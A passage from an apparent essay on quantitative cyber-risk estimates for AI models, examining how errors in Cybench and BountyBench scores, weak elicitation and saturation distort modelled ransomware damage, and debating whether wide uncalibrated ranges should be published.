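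Small choices in how to read a score also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on Cybench, but on only 37 of the 42 tasks in the benchmark's public repository. When Murray and colleagues counted the missing five as failures, the score fell to 48%. The model solved about 99% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 14% of the hard ones. The question to the experts concerns tasks that a model solves more than nine times out of ten, which would include only the easy group. On that reading, the closest match among the levels the simulated experts considered was a task that took the first human team to solve it 11 minutes. The researchers also credited the model with half of the medium tasks, which raised its level to a 43-minute task. They regard the two readings as almost perfectly consistent, but the higher one credits the model with more ability than the question allows.

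The BountyBench ranking seems to contain errors as well. It lists a flaw in the program MLflow under the same title in 31st and 45th place, though these may be two different flaws. Another entry is only a cut-off identification number, and the entry next to it begins with the same digits, which looks like a copying mistake. Since the conversion from score to difficulty adds up the positions of solved tasks, a few false entries could raise or lower a model's result.

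Errors in a benchmark score matter more than a mistake in one expert's answer because the same score feeds many parts of the risk model. In the ransomware scenario, the BountyBench score determines five factors: the number of groups, the attempts per group, and the chances of getting in, running malicious code and gaining higher privileges. Suppose weak elicitation lowers the score enough to make each factor 20% too low. The estimated harm would then be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, of what it should be. Asking more experts wouldn't help, because they would all base their estimates on the same wrong score.

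The published ranges don't include this uncertainty. When Murray and colleagues calculated the risk from the best AI of 2025, they used a single difficulty level for each benchmark instead of assigning probabilities to several. In an earlier hypothetical example, specialists expected $35 million in yearly damage from a model that scored 40% and $48 million from one that scored 60%, and the limit was $40 million. If a developer measures 40% but thinks there is a 40% chance that better testing would have produced 60%, the expected damage is 0.6 × $35 million + 0.4 × $48 million, or $40.2 million, which is just over the limit.

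Saturation also pushes estimates down until harder tests appear, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which helped Epoch AI separate Claude Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Weak elicitation and saturation both make an AI model look safer than it is, while contamination makes it look more dangerous. These errors may not balance out, so a developer should check for each one separately by giving testers more time and better tools, writing new tasks and reviewing a sample of the grader's decisions by hand.

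### Whether uncalibrated numbers are worth publishing

One objection to the whole approach is that uncalibrated numbers mislead people. An estimate of $103 million a year looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it and forget that the range extends to $1.75 billion. The number can also anchor later estimates, including those of reviewers who are supposed to correct it. A company could use it to present a guess as a scientific finding. It would be more accurate, though less impressive, to say "we don't know whether this is safe."

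Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are harder to correct. If a developer says that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, hardly any outcome can prove it wrong. Published numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree, as happened in the pilot study.

The reply is convincing about disagreement but weaker about correction. Estimates improve only if somebody compares them with outcomes, and this has hardly begun for SaferAI's models. When a range spans a factor of 200, few outcomes would force a review.

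A developer could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by using the numbers differently for different decisions. A rough estimate is good enough to choose which attack to study next or which step to defend. To justify a release, the developer should widen the range to account for errors in the score, then compare the upper end with the developer's limit. In the ransomware example, that means comparing $1.75 billion, rather than $103 million, with the limit. A developer that finds this too strict has a good reason to pay for the trials that would narrow the range.
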